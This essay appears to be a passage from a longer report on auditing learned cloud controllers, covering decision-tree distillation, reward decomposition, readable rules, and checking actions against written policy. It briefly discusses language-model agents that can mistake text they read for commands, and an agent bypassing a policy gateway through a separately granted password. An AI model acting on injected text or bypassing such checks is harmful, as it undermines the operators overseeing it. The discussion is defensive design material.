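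Meng and colleagues built a system of this kind, Metis, and tried it on two neural-network controllers, Pensieve and AuTO. Pensieve chooses one of six quality levels for the next few seconds of an internet video. AuTO sets the priority, speed limit and route of data transfers inside a data centre.

Metis first runs the neural network and records each situation and the action the network chose. If a decision tree learned only from these cases, choosing differently from the network could lead it into situations the network would have avoided, where it would have no examples to follow. So when the tree departs from the network's choices, Metis lets the network take over, records what it does, and adds those cases to the examples. It repeats this until the tree's decisions stay close to the network's.

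Metis then draws a new sample from the collection in which important decisions appear more often. The chance of picking a case is proportional to

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

V(s) is the total future reward the neural network can expect in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. For a web shop, one replica more or less on a quiet night changes little, but removing replicas just before a surge can lose a lot of reward, so the tree should be trained on more examples from before surges. In the tests with Pensieve, choosing examples this way improved video quality under 73% of the recorded network conditions.

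A standard algorithm then builds the tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates cases with different actions. It then prunes branches that add more complexity than accuracy. Pensieve's tree could grow to about 1,000 leaves, and pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%. AuTO's trees had 2,000 leaves each.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the copy makes the same decision as the original:

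fidelity = number of cases with the same action ÷ number of cases.

Pensieve's tree matched the original model's decisions 84.3% of the time, and the AuTO tree that handles long transfers matched 93.6% of the time. Both systems lost less than 2% of their performance when the trees replaced the original models, so most of the decisions that differed must have made little difference to performance.

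High fidelity can mean little for an autoscaler, though. If a learned controller made a decision every 15 seconds but changed something only 30 times a day, a decision tree with a single leaf that always predicted no change would have a fidelity of 99.5% and explain none of the changes. An auditor should ask for the fidelity on decisions that changed something.

The first test in Pensieve's tree was on the quality of the previous piece of video, which earlier hand-written methods had not used in this way. Meng and colleagues therefore rebuilt the network so that this input affected the output more directly, which raised video quality by 5.1% on average.

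Meng and colleagues also noticed that Pensieve rarely chose either of two middle quality levels. On a connection where the second-highest level was always the best choice, Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between the levels above and below it. Anyone with a record of Pensieve's choices could have noticed this, and other researchers already had. The tree was more useful for fixing the problem, because Meng and colleagues could add more examples of the neglected levels to the tree's training data without retraining the network. The resulting tree did about 1% better on average than the original network.

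A distilled copy of a model can choose different actions from the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to reroute electricity in a simulated grid with 14 substations, then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test cases, and its action was among the network's top three in 99.9%.

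The tree also controlled the grid better, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always picked the same action in the same situation. But the network's decisions depended mostly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree's depended mostly on which equipment was connected where.

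That result supports replacing the network with the tree, but not using the tree to explain the network. An auditor with one disputed decision should first run the tree on the recorded inputs. If the tree chooses a different action, as this one would about a fifth of the time, it cannot explain the decision. Even if the actions match, the tree may have reached its choice by a different process.

### A reward that favoured the wrong jobs

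Even an imperfect copy can show that a controller has learned something its designers did not intend. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, distilled a controller that decides which waiting job a supercomputer should run next into a decision tree. As in Metis, the tree made scheduling decisions and was corrected using the neural network's choices, for five rounds. To keep the tree small, they trained it only on decisions made when more than three jobs were waiting, since the choice hardly matters when the queue is short. On records of real jobs from two machines, the deeper trees came within 3% and 5% of the network's performance.

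The aim was to reduce the average slowdown, which is a job's waiting time plus its running time, divided by its running time. One obvious reward is to add up the slowdowns of all the jobs in the system and put a minus sign in front:

reward = −sum of (w + t) ÷ t,

where w is how long a job has waited so far and t is how long it takes to run. An auditor who read this formula would probably approve it.

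Li and colleagues trained a controller with this reward and distilled it into a decision tree. The top levels of the tree mostly tested how long each job had already waited, and the tree favoured the jobs that had waited longest. The controller had learned something close to first come, first served, the ordinary rule it was supposed to improve on. This happened because past waiting dominates the reward, although the controller can affect only future waiting. For example, if two jobs each need an hour, and one has waited five hours and the other one hour, they contribute −6 and −2 to the reward, so the controller gains more by getting the first one out of the queue.

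With a different reward, −sum of 1 ÷ t, the tree mostly tested how long a job would run and favoured short ones. Favouring short jobs is a good way to reduce average slowdown, because an hour's wait adds proportionally more to a ten-minute job than to a ten-hour one. Average waiting time and slowdown were up to 66% lower than with the first reward. The designers could have told from the poor results alone that something was wrong with the first controller, but from the tree they could also see what to change.

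### One value for each goal

Many controllers have to balance several goals, and a single reward doesn't show how they trade one goal against another. Reward decomposition splits the reward into one part for each goal and trains a separate network to estimate the future reward for each part. The controller adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Because the estimates stay separate, anyone can see afterwards how much estimated reward the controller gave up on one goal to gain more on another.

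Suppose the shop used a reinforcement-learning controller of this kind instead of its forecaster, with two goals and the following estimates.

| Action | User satisfaction | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 replicas | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Go down to 12 | 24 | −12 | 12 |

The controller goes down to 12 replicas because the saving of 8 on costs outweighs the loss of 6 in satisfaction. An auditor can see from this that the controller made a trade-off and that its own estimates included some harm to customers. The company can then consider whether it wants that trade-off. If satisfaction counted for 50% more, the total would be 25 for 20 replicas and 24 for 12, so the controller would keep all 20.

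*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) applies this idea in a tool called XRL-DINE and tests it on a simulated web application. The controller could add or remove servers. It could also show optional content, such as recommendations, to fewer visitors, which saves computing power but reduces revenue. Its three goals were user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, weighted 4, 2 and 1 respectively.

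In their main example, when requests rise, the controller stops showing the optional content and runs eight servers instead of ten. This keeps pages fast and cuts costs but reduces revenue. For several steps, the revenue estimates favour adding a server, but the controller does nothing. The chart for one of these steps shows that satisfaction contributed most to the decision, but "do nothing" ranked ahead of "add a server" only because running costs also made a small contribution. A developer who would prefer more revenue can see from this which weights to reconsider.

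XRL-DINE also flags decisions that deserve attention, so developers don't have to study such a chart for every one. It flags a decision when one goal's estimates differ sharply between actions and the controller did not take the action that scored best for that goal. Developers can set how large the difference has to be. Across 62,000 simulated steps, the share of decisions flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on this setting.

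The advantage of these numbers over attribution scores and distilled trees is that the controller itself added them up to make its choice, so no separate model has to reconstruct them. But they don't explain why the network for satisfaction produced 24 and not 28. The designers also have to split the reward before training, because an auditor can't split it afterward for a controller that learned from a single total. A tree, by contrast, can be fitted to almost any finished controller. And the method works only for controllers that estimate the value of each action, which many modern reinforcement-learning controllers don't do.

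The charts can be hard to interpret when actions take effect at different speeds. In the simulation, a new server needs time to start, while dropping optional content speeds up pages at once, so the controller may favour dropping content only because it works sooner. Feit and colleagues had not yet tested the charts on people, but a later user study did.

### Explanations in an operator's own terms

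A decision tree can be accurate and still be a poor explanation. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video controller that chose low quality although its buffer of downloaded video was recovering. A tool that extends Metis produced a tree with 195 tests. Even after pruning, the path to this one decision went through seven tests on different measurements at different times. An operator would more naturally say that the connection had just got much worse.

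Agua produces explanations of that sort. Its developers give a language model a survey of the field and prompt it to list concepts that might influence the controller, such as "volatile network conditions" or "rapidly depleting buffer". An operator edits the list, and the software removes concepts that are too similar. The language model then describes each recorded situation in words, and a second model compares the description with each concept and rates the match as low, medium or high. From these ratings, Agua learns to recognise the concepts in the controller's internal numbers. A weighted sum then maps the concepts to the controller's decision, and the weights provide the explanation. Agua needs the language model only during this preparation, not to explain a decision.

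The explanation for the low-quality choice was mainly "extreme network degradation", with a small contribution from "recent network improvement". Patel and colleagues checked this against the data. The time to receive two seconds of video had gone from one second to three, then down to two, which fits both concepts.

Agua's fidelity was 98.3% for the video controller, compared with 94.6% for the full tree. For a system that detects attacks on websites, both scored above 99%. The gap was largest for a controller that sets the speed of data transfers, where Agua reached 93.6% and the tree 21.5%. So a tree is not always a usable copy, even of a fairly small controller.

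High fidelity shows that the concepts are enough to reproduce the decisions, but the controller may have used something else that correlates with those concepts. Niedermayer and colleagues found that Agua's concepts could account for less than 15% of the variation in each of the three controllers' internal numbers. When they looked only at the strongest patterns in those numbers, they rated the concepts as "substantially" complete for the transfer controller and "moderately" complete for the other two.

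The second test is easier to pass than it sounds, because any eight concepts can usually account for any eight patterns completely, whatever the concepts mean, much as any two different directions on a map are enough to describe every position on it. The first test may be too strict, because much of the variation might not affect decisions. Neither test provides good evidence that the controller uses a concept like "volatile network conditions".

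Nobody seems to have built a list of concepts for autoscalers yet. For the shop, it might include "afternoon lull", "sale in progress" and "measurements out of date". An auditor or manager would understand these at once. But the list also limits the possible explanations. If nobody thought to include "sale in progress", Agua would have to explain the forecast using the other concepts.

Some newer autoscalers write their own explanations. *DIMWIT* (2026) replaces the standard Kubernetes scaling rule with pretrained models that set the number of replicas every 15 seconds. One of them, Anthropic's language model Opus 5.5, receives measurements such as processor and memory use, along with its own earlier decisions and the reasons it gave for them. An auditor therefore needs those earlier reasons as well as the measurements to reconstruct a later decision.

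The ordinary logs would be little help in explaining the model's decisions. *DIMWIT* applies a decision by setting both the minimum and maximum number of replicas to the number the model chose, and Kubernetes then carries out the change. Kubernetes' own records would presumably show the change as the result of a limit that somebody had set.

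## The case for using only controllers that people can read

An auditor who relies on a post-hoc explanation has to check both the controller and the explanation. If the controller is itself a short formula or a small decision tree, no separate explanation is needed. The auditor can put the recorded inputs into the controller and follow the calculation to the answer.

Suppose the shop replaced its trained forecaster with a formula that adds the change over the past half hour to the current load. Load had fallen from 1,720 to 1,480 requests a second, so the forecast would be 1,480 − 240 = 1,240, and the controller would request 13 replicas (1,240 ÷ 100, rounded up). The actual load was 1,900, so this forecast would be about as bad as the original. But the auditor could see at once that the formula assumes a fall will continue, and the engineers could debate and change that assumption.

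### Rudin's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is secret. A forecaster that a cloud provider rents out without publishing how it works is therefore a black box to the customer, even if its formula is short.

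Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin adds that even an explanation that gives the same decision as the model may base it on different inputs.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data made up of named, meaningful measurements. On such data, simple models often do about as well as neural networks once analysts have prepared it properly. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a secret scoring system with more than 130 factors, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of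 different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data and correcting them.

The argument might carry over to autoscalers, because their inputs, such as load, memory use and the number of waiting requests, are data of this kind. But Rudin's examples are predictions about fixed records, while a controller's actions change its later inputs, and small differences between two controllers can build up over a day. The claim therefore needs separate evidence from controllers.

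Rudin also describes how to produce a short model, which is to choose the one with the lowest value of

share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model.

The size might be the number of conditions in a decision tree, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra condition is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A tree with five conditions and an 8% error rate scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. One with 200 conditions and a 6% error rate scores 0.06 + 2 = 2.06, so the small tree is much better, since lower scores are better. Finding the best model can take a lot of computing, and Rudin concedes that it also takes people who know the field.

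For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the company has to prove that no such model exists. This would come close to a ban, because failing to find a model doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker alternative is more practical. It would require a company that sells a black box to report how well readable methods did on the same task. For an autoscaler, this could mean running the standard Kubernetes formula in a simulator on the same recorded load. Khilji and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their retest.

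Rudin writes mostly about decisions in courts and hospitals, which are different in kind from choosing the number of replicas in a web shop. But Rudin's other main reason for wanting a readable model is troubleshooting, which applies to any service that can fail.

### How Autopilot sets a memory limit

Google's Autopilot is good evidence that a controller can learn from data, stay readable and work at large scale. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system then managed services accounting for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines. The system can change the number of replicas, but the paper concentrates on memory limits, which cap how much memory each replica may use. A replica may be killed if its limit is too low, while too high a limit reserves unused memory that other important programs could have used. Engineers who set limits by hand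 usually ask for too much memory, because a crash is worse for them than waste.

Rzadca and colleagues made it a requirement that the owner of a service could get an explanation of its limits. They therefore built the learned part of Autopilot from many simple models instead of one complicated one. Autopilot records the peak memory use in each five-minute window. Each model then tries every possible limit L and calculates

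cost of L = (overrun weight × samples above L) + (underrun weight × samples below L) + (change weight, if L differs from the last limit).

Overruns represent killed replicas and delayed customers, and underruns represent machines that Google pays for but doesn't use. The model also penalizes changes to the limit, because a replica with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine. It picks the limit with the lowest total penalty and adds a safety margin. Each model has its own margin and reduces the weight of older samples at its own rate.

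Autopilot also chooses a model for each service. It keeps a running penalty score for how each model's limits would have performed on the service's actual memory use, and picks the model with the lowest score, again with a penalty for switching. This is easier than reinforcement learning, where a controller normally observes only the result of the action it took, because Autopilot can use its measurements to calculate the penalty for nearly every limit it might have set. Owners can also learn about a service from the model chosen for it, since a model that is slow to change its limits is usually chosen for a service whose memory use is erratic.

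A small example leaves out the smoothing, the penalty for changes and the safety margin. Of ten memory samples, six are at 2 GB, three at 3 GB and one at 4 GB. The underrun weight is 1.

| Limit | Samples above | Samples below | Cost if overrun weight is 5 | Cost if overrun weight is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 GB | 1 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 4 GB | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With an overrun weight of 5, the best-scoring limit is 4 GB. With a weight of 2.5, it is 3 GB. If the limit dropped overnight and the service then ran out of memory, an auditor could redo the calculation and trace the drop to the change in weight. The auditor could also work out that the limit changes at a weight of 3, so a cut from 5 to 3.5 would have left it at 4 GB.

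An owner who reads the formula might also object that it counts samples without regard to their size. With a limit of 3 GB, a peak of 3.1 GB counts as much as a peak of 10 GB.

The full calculation is all arithmetic, but it is longer, and nobody could do it at a glance. To redo it, an auditor needs the smoothed history, the previous limits, the running scores and five weights.

### What Google measured

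Rzadca and colleagues measured slack, the share of the memory limit that a service doesn't use, in 20,000 services. Average slack was 23% under Autopilot's learned models. Where engineers set limits by hand, it was 46% in the group where the system kills a replica only when its machine is short of memory, and 60% in the group where the system kills any replica that goes over its limit.

These comparisons are observational. Google didn't assign services to the groups at random, and engineers may have kept manual limits for services with erratic memory use, which would have had high slack anyway. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 services that moved to Autopilot. Their average slack fell from 75% in the month before the move to 20% in the month after. This is stronger evidence because it compares the same services before and after the move, although the sample includes only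 those that moved successfully.

Autopilot also has a simpler method, which takes a statistic such as the 98th percentile of recent memory use, giving older samples less weight, and adds 10–15%. This method is easier to read than the learned models, but its average slack was 31%, eight percentage points more than theirs. Its simplicity might explain the extra slack, but its replicas also ran out of memory less often, 0.002 times a day each compared with 0.013 for the learned models. The learned models did better on the most serious failures, in which a service lost many replicas in a day.

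Autopilot is evidence that a readable controller can do much better than people setting limits by hand. But Google didn't report how a neural network would have done on the same services, so a black box might have done even better.

Readable limits don't prevent every misunderstanding. Google's dashboard shows service owners the limits Autopilot would set, even for services that don't use it, so they can judge Autopilot before they switch. Yet one team blamed Autopilot for memory failures in its program and took a few weeks to find the real cause, a rare bug in the program itself.

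### A scheduling rule written by a machine

Software can now write control rules that people can read. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, prompts language models to rewrite a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used the system to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The aim was to reduce the number of processors left idle when a machine runs out of memory and can't take another job.

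AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and tested changes in a simulator on past workloads. For each machine that could take a job, the resulting rule calculates

c = processors the job needs ÷ processors free on the machine

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free on the machine

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg is more likely to choose a machine with a higher score, though other objectives also affect the choice. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 16 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.5, and the score is −(0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8. Machine A scores higher because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory. On machine B, the job would leave 18 processors but only 8 GB of memory free.

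Google tested the rule on data that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it on all its machines. Measurements since then show that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule can do only limited harm, because it ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

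Novikov and colleagues also report that Google chose this rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The debate needs direct comparisons like this from production systems, but they neither describe the reinforcement learning approach nor give figures for it, so outsiders can't judge how good it was. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports new uses in Google's infrastructure, including a 20% cut in the data that its Spanner database writes to storage for each request, but gives no new figure for the scheduling rule.

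### What readability costs in performance

Most published comparisons that give figures come from simulators. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a decision tree with Decima, a reinforcement-learning controller that decides which part of a large data-processing job to run next. In batches of 20 jobs, the average job took 191 seconds with the tree, 199 with Decima, 264 when the jobs shared the machines equally and 363 when they ran in order of arrival.

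The tree's lead over Decima is small compared with the variation between batches, and it depends partly on a hand-written rule that divides workers equally among jobs. Hu, Wang and colleagues distilled the tree from Decima and combined it with this rule. When they used Decima's way of dividing workers instead, the jobs took significantly longer. The experiment suggests that a readable controller need not make worse decisions than a neural network, but building this one required training the neural network first.

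The tree was also easier to repair. On ten jobs that Decima handled badly, further training made the tree between 1% and 22% faster but barely helped Decima. This fits Rudin's claim that people can improve a model more easily when they understand it. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) also reports that short programs people can read and edit performed well against deep reinforcement learning, though on factory scheduling problems rather than in a cloud.

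There is less evidence on autoscaling itself. Li, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2026), in *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices*, built AutoSLO, which searches for formulas that turn measurements into a number of replicas. In one-hour tests on a demonstration web shop, it used 12.4 replicas on average, against 25.1 for the standard Kubernetes autoscaler. AutoSLO missed its response-time target 2.6 times per test, for less than two minutes each time, while the standard autoscaler never did. People can read both controllers, so the comparison is little help in judging how much performance is lost by requiring readability. AutoSLO may have used fewer replicas mostly because it accepted a few misses, since the standard autoscaler would also have used fewer with a higher target for processor use.

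Sinan's large savings don't show how much operators would lose by using only readable controllers, because the rule it beat was a cautious threshold rule, and a better readable controller could have been built. In Agua's tests, a decision tree failed to copy the data-transfer controller. This suggests that some controllers can't easily be reduced to a readable tree, although a tree that made different decisions might still have performed well.

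Some engineers use machine learning for only a small part of a controller. *Learning to Score* (2026) keeps a job scheduler's existing scoring functions and uses reinforcement learning to adjust their weights. According to the paper, a fully learned scheduler might perform much better, but its safety in production is in doubt.

Requiring readable controllers would limit operations agents most, because nobody can reduce a language model to a short rule. A company could still use language models to write rules for people to check in advance, as Google did with Borg, but it could not use an agent to investigate faults that no written rule covers.

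### Short code that nobody could follow

People may read every line of a rule and still not know what it will do. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, count a rule as interpretable only if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They studied rules from FunSearch, the system that preceded AlphaEvolve. The rules assign items of different sizes to bins as the items arrive, with the goal of using as few bins as possible, much as a scheduler fits jobs onto machines.

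Herrmann and Pallez could follow one rule, a list of 11 tests, and found that ten of its lines made no difference in practice. Another rule was only a few lines long, but one line subtracted the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, and they couldn't tell from the code what this achieved. After several rounds of experiments, they concluded that, roughly, the rule uses a bin if the item fits exactly or would leave more than about 20 units of space, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. They write that they would have needed the same experiments to understand a black box.

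Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two thresholds. The rule puts an item in a bin that the item would almost fill. If there is no such bin, it chooses one where the item would leave plenty of room, and otherwise it opens a new bin. With well-chosen thresholds, this rule beat the two machine-written rules by an average of 0.71% and 0.12%. The obscure code therefore had no performance advantage, as Rudin would expect, although Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing a better rule was possible may have helped them find one.

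Decision trees become harder to understand as they grow. The largest trees that Hu, Wang and colleagues tested had up to 1,000 leaves. An auditor could still follow a single decision through at most 30 tests, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind or predict how it would treat a new job. Most of those leaves may be unnecessary. On nine of the ten difficult jobs, a tree with at most 50 leaves and at most five tests per decision was no more than about 4% slower than the largest tree, and sometimes faster. On the other job it was 14% slower.

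Programs that search for rules may produce long ones unless their designers add a penalty for length, such as Rudin's λ. AutoSLO rewards a formula for meeting its target with few replicas, regardless of length, and its settings would allow a formula with tens of thousands of terms. In *HELIOS* (2026), a language model writes programs that place services across several cloud providers. These programs are kept short by giving them prepared inputs, such as a service's recent trend, but the auditor then also has to read the code that prepares the inputs.

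### Where the numbers came from

A readable rule may still contain numbers that nobody can justify. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rules for a cache, a small, fast store that must keep discarding old items to make room. One of these rules is about 20 lines long and contains nearly 20 constants. For example, it adds 20 points to an item's score for each time a program has used the item and subtracts 25 if the item is larger than three-quarters of those in the cache.

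Anyone can calculate an item's score from this code. But it subtracts 25 points rather than 15 only because this rule did best of 500 candidates on a week of disk traffic from one machine. The rule did well elsewhere too, beating all 14 established methods on 48% of the collection's 105 recordings. The language model cost about $7 for eight such searches. The effort of building readable controllers, one of the obstacles Rudin identified, is therefore becoming less of a problem, though it may now take longer to understand a rule than to produce one.

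The same question applies to Borg's rule. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free would score −2.5 for the job in the example and beat machine A, which has half as much room. Best fit, a common packing method, does the opposite and picks the fullest machine that can take the job. Novikov and colleagues support their formula with test results but do not explain why emptier machines should come first.

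If people don't know why a rule works, they can't easily tell when it will stop working. The machine-written packing rules do well because small items are rare, so a small gap in a bin is useless and worth avoiding. If many small items began to arrive, the rules would waste space, and the code contains no warning of this. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five such rules on a wide range of packing problems and, according to Herrmann and Pallez, found that many did poorly outside a narrow group of problems.

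Google's engineers chose Autopilot's weights partly by trial. They ran many combinations on recorded workloads, looked at the services that did unusually badly, gave the unacceptable cases more influence, and repeated the process. An auditor who traces a memory limit to an overrun weight of 2.5 would still have to find out who chose 2.5 and which services they tested it on. Rzadca and colleagues say the weights roughly correspond to the cost of lost business and the cost of machines, which at least gives the auditor a standard for judging them.

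AutoSLO chooses its formulas by a less readable method. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicts whether each candidate formula would meet the target, and AutoSLO uses those predictions to choose. It can also replace its formulas as often as once a minute, but a short formula at least fits in a log entry.

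## The case for checking every action against written policy

A company may want to keep a controller that nobody can read, because it performs better or because no readable equivalent exists, as with an operations agent. The company can still decide in advance what the controller may do. If people wrote and approved a rule that limits removals to 25% in ten minutes, and every removal has to pass it, the company can answer for the shop's removal without knowing why the forecaster predicted 1,200 requests a second. Companies already treat employees this way, as when a manager lets a clerk approve refunds of up to $500 without needing to know how the clerk thinks.

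AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat an agent's language model as untrusted, because it is unpredictable and can mistake text it reads for commands. The model can act only through other software that carries out its requests, so a company can check each request against written policy at that point. AWS finds the alternatives inadequate on their own. Fixed workflows remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and people tire of approving every step. Instructions in the model's prompt are weaker still, because the model would have to enforce them on itself.

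The approach also appeals to an auditor because a rule about replicas stays the same when the company retrains its forecaster or replaces it with an agent. It is the only one of the four views that can stop an action before it happens, and the only one that directly addresses who or what permitted it. People still need to be able to read the rules, but not the controller. The rules must therefore be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, a condition AWS accepts.

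### From a sentence to a rule

The shop's policy starts as two sentences, one setting the minimum of 10 replicas and the other limiting removals. The text needs an owner, perhaps the head of the shop's operations team, and approval from somebody with authority. Without a record of their names and a date, an auditor can establish that a rule applied but not that the company had decided on it.

An engineer then translates each sentence into code. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* includes a sample rule that caps the number of replicas. Turned round, it gives the shop's minimum:

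`object.spec.replicas >= params.minReplicas`

The left side is the number of replicas the service would have if the command went through. The right side is the minimum, in this case 10, which the company keeps in a separate settings entry. The rule is true for a request of 12 and false for a request of 9. This is policy as code in its simplest form. Keeping the minimum separate from the rule lets the company use a lower one for a test copy of the shop. But an auditor needs the versions of both the rule and the setting, since somebody could change 10 to 5 without touching the rule.

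The second sentence is harder to translate. Kubernetes gives a rule the state of the service before and after the command, so the rule can compare 20 with 12, but Kubernetes doesn't supply a history. A rule that only compared before and after would allow a cut from 20 to 15, then to 12, then to 10, which together would remove half the shop's replicas. A controller that makes a decision every 15 seconds could make all three cuts in half a minute. To enforce the sentence, the rule also needs a record of what happened in the previous ten minutes.

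The shop could use the standard Kubernetes autoscaler's limit on removals, set to 25% and 600 seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the proposal for these settings, shows how quickly percentages compound. A service that may add 900% a minute grows from 1 replica to 10, then 100, then 1,000. Microsoft's *Understand scaler configurations* describes the period as the time before the limit can be applied again, which a reader could take to mean a pause after each removal. The shop's policy sentence instead limits the total removed in any ten minutes. If the controller removed two replicas at ten past three, the sentence would allow three more removals by twenty past, but a pause would not.

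Test cases settle such questions before the rule goes into use.

| Situation | Replicas requested | Replicas allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 replicas, none removed in the past ten minutes | 15 | 15 |
| 20 replicas, none removed in the past ten minutes | 14 | 15 |
| 15 replicas, five removed four minutes ago | 14 | 15 |
| 18 replicas, none removed in the past ten minutes | 13 | 14, because 25% of 18 is 4.5 |
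| 10 replicas, none removed in the past ten minutes | 9 | 10 |

The fourth case is a decision about rounding, and the policy's owner should make it, not the engineer who happens to write the code.

Even a very short coded rule can differ from the written policy it implements. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permission rules. The written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A test case with that amount would have revealed the mistake.

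Amazon's service can also use a language model to translate plain English into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and parameters, and converts it into a mathematical formula to look for faults. For example, it can prove that a rule never allows anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also find rules that contradict each other. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, so a rule permitting gold members' refunds under $100 has no effect if another forbids their refunds under $500. But a limit of "under 500" is consistent, so these checks would probably not detect that it differs from the original English sentence.

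The same analysis can help the person who approves a change. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An engineer adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but the software reports that it is more permissive. For example, it allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version would have refused. After approval, the new version needs its own identifier so that later log entries can refer to it.

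### Where the check happens

An enforcement point is a component that every action must pass through and that allows, alters or refuses it. Kubernetes can evaluate rules in its API server, which already receives every command. For agents, Amazon uses a gateway between the agent and its tools that refuses every request unless a rule permits it. This policy layer became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools that leaves out any the rules would always refuse, so the list does not reveal those tools to the language model.

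The gateway can check only the requests that go through it. If an administrator has also given the agent a password for the shop's servers, the agent may be able to bypass the gateway and its rules. An auditor therefore needs a list of the agent's routes to the system as well as a list of the gateway's rules.

A rule can also exist but have no effect. In Kubernetes, a separate entry determines where each rule applies, and in the manual's first example that entry covers only the test environment. The entry also determines whether a failed check blocks the command, sends a warning or only adds a note to the audit log. The manual's sample rules cover commands that create or update a service, so they would not apply to commands that delete one.

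Companies also have to decide what happens when the check itself breaks, for instance because of a mistake in the rule. By default, Kubernetes rejects the command, which is safer when a controller tries to remove replicas but could stop an autoscaler from adding them during a surge. The alternative setting lets the command through unchecked. Companies must make a similar choice for when a settings entry is missing, such as the one that holds the shop's minimum of 10.

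The verdict also depends on the accuracy of the facts supplied to the check. AWS's discount rule uses a customer's membership level and the size of the order. The membership level comes from a sign-in token that the language model can't alter, but the model fills in the order size. The rule can refuse an order of 40, but it can't detect whether the model entered 50 by mistake. For the shop, the current number of replicas should come from Kubernetes, not from the controller that is asking to remove some.

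### The shop's log entry

Policy-bound logging records, for each action, the written rule the enforcement point checked, the rule's version, the facts used in the check and the result. The shop's entry might look like this, with some details invented.

| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The same as in the decision record, which has the forecast and the measurements |
| Requested by | The shop's autoscaler, using forecaster version 41 |
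| Action requested | 12 replicas |
| Facts used | 20 replicas running and none removed in the past ten minutes, both from Kubernetes |
| Minimum replicas, version 3 | 12 is at least 10: passed |
| Removal limit, version 7 | 25% of 20 is 5, and the request would remove 8: removal cut to 5 |
| Minimum replicas, version 3, second check | 15 is at least 10: passed |
| Action allowed | 15 replicas |
| Owner and approval | Head of shop operations; both versions approved on 2 March |

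An altered action is a new action, so it needs a second check. In this case the check could not have failed, since 15 is more than 12. But if a budget rule also capped the shop at 14 replicas, no number would satisfy both that cap and the removal limit, which requires at least 15. The written policy would then have to state which rule takes priority.

An auditor can use this entry to recalculate the verdict by hand and identify the person responsible for the rule. As with the decision record, the auditor would still have to confirm that nobody had changed the entry.

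Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program that evaluates rules for other software, can already log much of this. According to its *Decision Logs*, an entry can include a unique identifier, the facts supplied, the result, the time, the revision of the set of rules and the identifiers of the rules involved. The log also includes any labels that companies attach to rules, which could give the owner's name. If a rule looked something up while it ran, such as the number of replicas ten minutes earlier, the log can keep the answer so somebody can repeat the check later.

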